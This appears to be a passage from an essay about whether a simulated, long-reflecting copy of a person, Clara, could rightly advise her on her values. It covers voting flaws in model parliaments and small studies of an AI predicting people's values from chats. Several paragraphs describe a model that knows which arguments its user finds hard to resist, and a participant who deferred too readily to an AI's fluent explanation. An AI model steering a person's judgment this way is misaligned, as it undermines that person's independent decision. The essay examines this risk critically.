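The problem would be much smaller if most reasonable procedures led to similar conclusions, as they may for some questions. Few models of Clara would tell her to torture cats, whatever order they read their books in, so she can be confident that doing so would be a mistake by her own standards. But the models may disagree about how much she owes her brother. Arbital takes a similar view of disagreement between people, in which an AI could prevent a catastrophe that nearly everyone would want to avoid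 and leave people to choose their own pizza toppings.

A parliament of models would also require choosing a procedure, because somebody has to set its voting rules. In one version, delegates negotiate knowing that a random one of them will become dictator if talks fail. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a serious flaw in this version. Suppose 1% of delegates want an outcome that is 100 times as bad for everyone else as the best outcome is good. For the others, a 1% chance of that outcome cancels out a 99% chance of the best one, so the malicious delegates could demand almost anything. A parliament of Claras that included a few cruel versions might have the same problem.

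Alternatively, Clara could treat the models as advisors with no final authority. If the debater and the nurse disagree about her brother, she can listen to both and decide what kind of sister to be. Even if every model were ruthless, she could refuse to follow them. The fact that a procedure would make her ruthless doesn't by itself give her a reason to become ruthless, though some philosophers would say that by refusing she was making a mistake about her own good.

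### Clara after a thousand years

Suppose a computer could simulate Clara in enough detail for the model to think, read and argue as she would. It runs for a thousand simulated years, with good company and all the information it wants, while a few hours pass for Clara. It then gives her three pieces of advice:

- She should pay her brother's landlord directly, because he is gambling again.
- She should spend half her savings on protecting wild insects.
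- She should stop playing the piano, for a reason that depends on concepts she couldn't learn in her lifetime.

If the criterion is how much of Clara's mind carries over, even a small yearly loss matters over a thousand years. Suppose the model loses 1% of its remaining connections to the original Clara each year. After 69 years, about half would be left, since 0.99^69 ≈ 0.50. After a thousand years, about four in every 100,000 would be left, since 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004. Psychological continuity would survive, because each day's model would be strongly connected to the next day's. To keep half of the original connections for a thousand years, the model could lose only about 0.07% of those remaining each year.

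A computer could store all of Clara's memories, so the model need not lose them. But it might remember every piano lesson and no longer understand why she enjoyed them. Tests of moral character could miss this. If the model is honest, patient and kind, people might readily accept it as the same Clara, especially if it had become kinder than she is.

The model could pass the coherence test that Pugh and colleagues favour even after replacing all of Clara's original values one by one. Passing would be a good reason to regard the new values as the model's own, but it wouldn't give them authority over Clara, who hasn't gone through those changes. To judge the advice about insects, she would have to see how it fits with what she values today. For instance, she may already dislike needless suffering but have assumed that insects can't suffer.

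Narrative continuity raises a similar difficulty. The model may have a truthful and intelligible life story in which it came to love insects over centuries, but Clara can't claim those centuries as her own experience. Her own story could be that she asked for advice, found some of it convincing and changed her plans. That would explain her change of mind about insects if she can say what convinced her. If she gave up the piano only because the model told her to, she could explain what she did, but not why music no longer deserved her time.

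The three pieces of advice differ most clearly in distance. The advice about the landlord is close, because Clara would agree as soon as she saw her brother's bank statements. The advice about insects is probably at a medium distance, if a few years of studying biology and philosophy would persuade her. The advice about the piano is far, and following it would take away something she loves. She has little reason to follow it, but if the model had instead warned her against selling the piano, she might reasonably wait before selling.

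### What the original Clara can endorse

A patient with a brain stimulator can accept a change before it happens or after living with it. Clara never lives the thousand years, so "she endorsed it" has to mean something else, and several things might count as her endorsement.

She could approve of the procedure before the simulation starts, but her approval, like a patient's wish to discover a new life, wouldn't show that she accepts whatever the simulation produces.

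The finished model could approve of its own values, but that adds as little as approval that a stimulator produced.

Or she could hear the model's reasons and accept or reject them while her own judgment is still unchanged. This is an advantage over an implant, and it puts her in a better position than patients who had to judge stimulation with a brain that the current might already have affected. Clara can examine the new values before adopting any of them, sleep on the advice, or discuss it with her brother.

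But her judgment may not stay independent for long. A model with her memories and a thousand years of practice would know which arguments she finds hard to resist. If it could also have persuaded her to spend her savings on yachts, her agreement about the insects would be little evidence that the model is right about them. As a safeguard, models that reached different conclusions could argue in front of her, and she could check their claims with people who have no stake in the outcome.

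She could also ask the model to stop at intervals, perhaps after one year, ten years and a hundred, and explain itself. The earlier versions would be closer to her and easier to understand, and they could tell her whether the later ones still seemed sensible. If the ten-year model was horrified by the hundred-year model, she would know to look for the problem in what changed between them.

The requirement that Clara accept the advice lets her present mistakes block good advice as well as bad. If she refuses to hear anything against her brother, she will reject the warning about his gambling too. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying that a person's volition can differ from the decision they would actually make. Still, his rule for helping humans seems right for a friend or a doctor, who shouldn't claim to be acting on Clara's wishes if she has heard the argument and still disagrees.

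### Machine models of real people's values

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can describe the values people hold now, though nobody can simulate a thousand years of a person's reflection. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion called "Day" for about a month. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about their work, friends, hobbies and worries. In their instructions, the researchers asked Day to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values. Participants also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire that scores 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature.

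An AI then used the chats to predict each person's questionnaire answers. On the six-point scale, it matched their answers exactly 30% of the time, came within one point 64% of the time, and missed by two points or more the other 36%. Two people answering at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time.

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind comparison in which 20 participants each saw two charts of their values, one based on their own answers and the other on the AI's predictions. Five preferred the AI's chart, while the other 15 thought their own answers represented them better. With so few people, the true rate of preference for the AI's chart could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

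Some of the five had good reasons. One realized she had misread several questions that the AI had interpreted correctly. Another said that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle, and that the AI's bolder chart was closer to how she would answer a second time. In these cases, the AI may have corrected errors in how people reported their values, without changing or improving the values themselves.

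The AI also made a mistake that would matter a great deal in an idealized model. One participant, P6, had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it 2 because he had never talked about it. After reading the AI's explanation, he agreed that he didn't really think about the subject. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. He might have learned something true about himself, but a fluent explanation had also led him to give up his own answer. If an AI can have this effect after a month of small talk, Clara should be careful with a model that has spent centuries thinking about her.

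In another test, participants rated AI-written answers to questions about topics such as wealth and community, without knowing how the AI had produced them. On a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"), answers based on the person's chats averaged 77% and those based on the questionnaire averaged 73%. Answers based on random values scored 51%, and answers meant to express the opposite of the person's values scored 35%. However, the ratings reflected style as well as values. People sometimes recognized their opinions in words they would never use, and an answer could sound like them but get their opinion wrong.

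All of this concerns present values. The questionnaire told participants to answer according to who they were, "not who you'd like to be", and the AI tried to reproduce their answers. One participant noticed that the AI had copied his habit of starting sentences with filler words, and decided to drop the habit. A model of the person he wishes he were should leave it out, even though a good model of him as he is should include it.

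Similarly, another participant rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, while the AI gave it 2. She thought the difference was fair, because she cared about nature a lot but did little for it. To build an idealized model of her, someone would have to decide whether to start from what she said or from what she did. More data about her might not settle this, since both descriptions are already accurate.

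Researchers could test the simplest kind of idealization with the same method. An AI could predict how people's choices would change if they learned a particular fact, such as how a charity they support spends its money. The researchers would then tell them the fact and see whether the prediction was right. To test medium distances, they could replace the single fact with a year-long course, although they would have to check that the course had informed the students and not just pressured them. They couldn't test the simulated thousand years this way, because the real Clara will never live that long.
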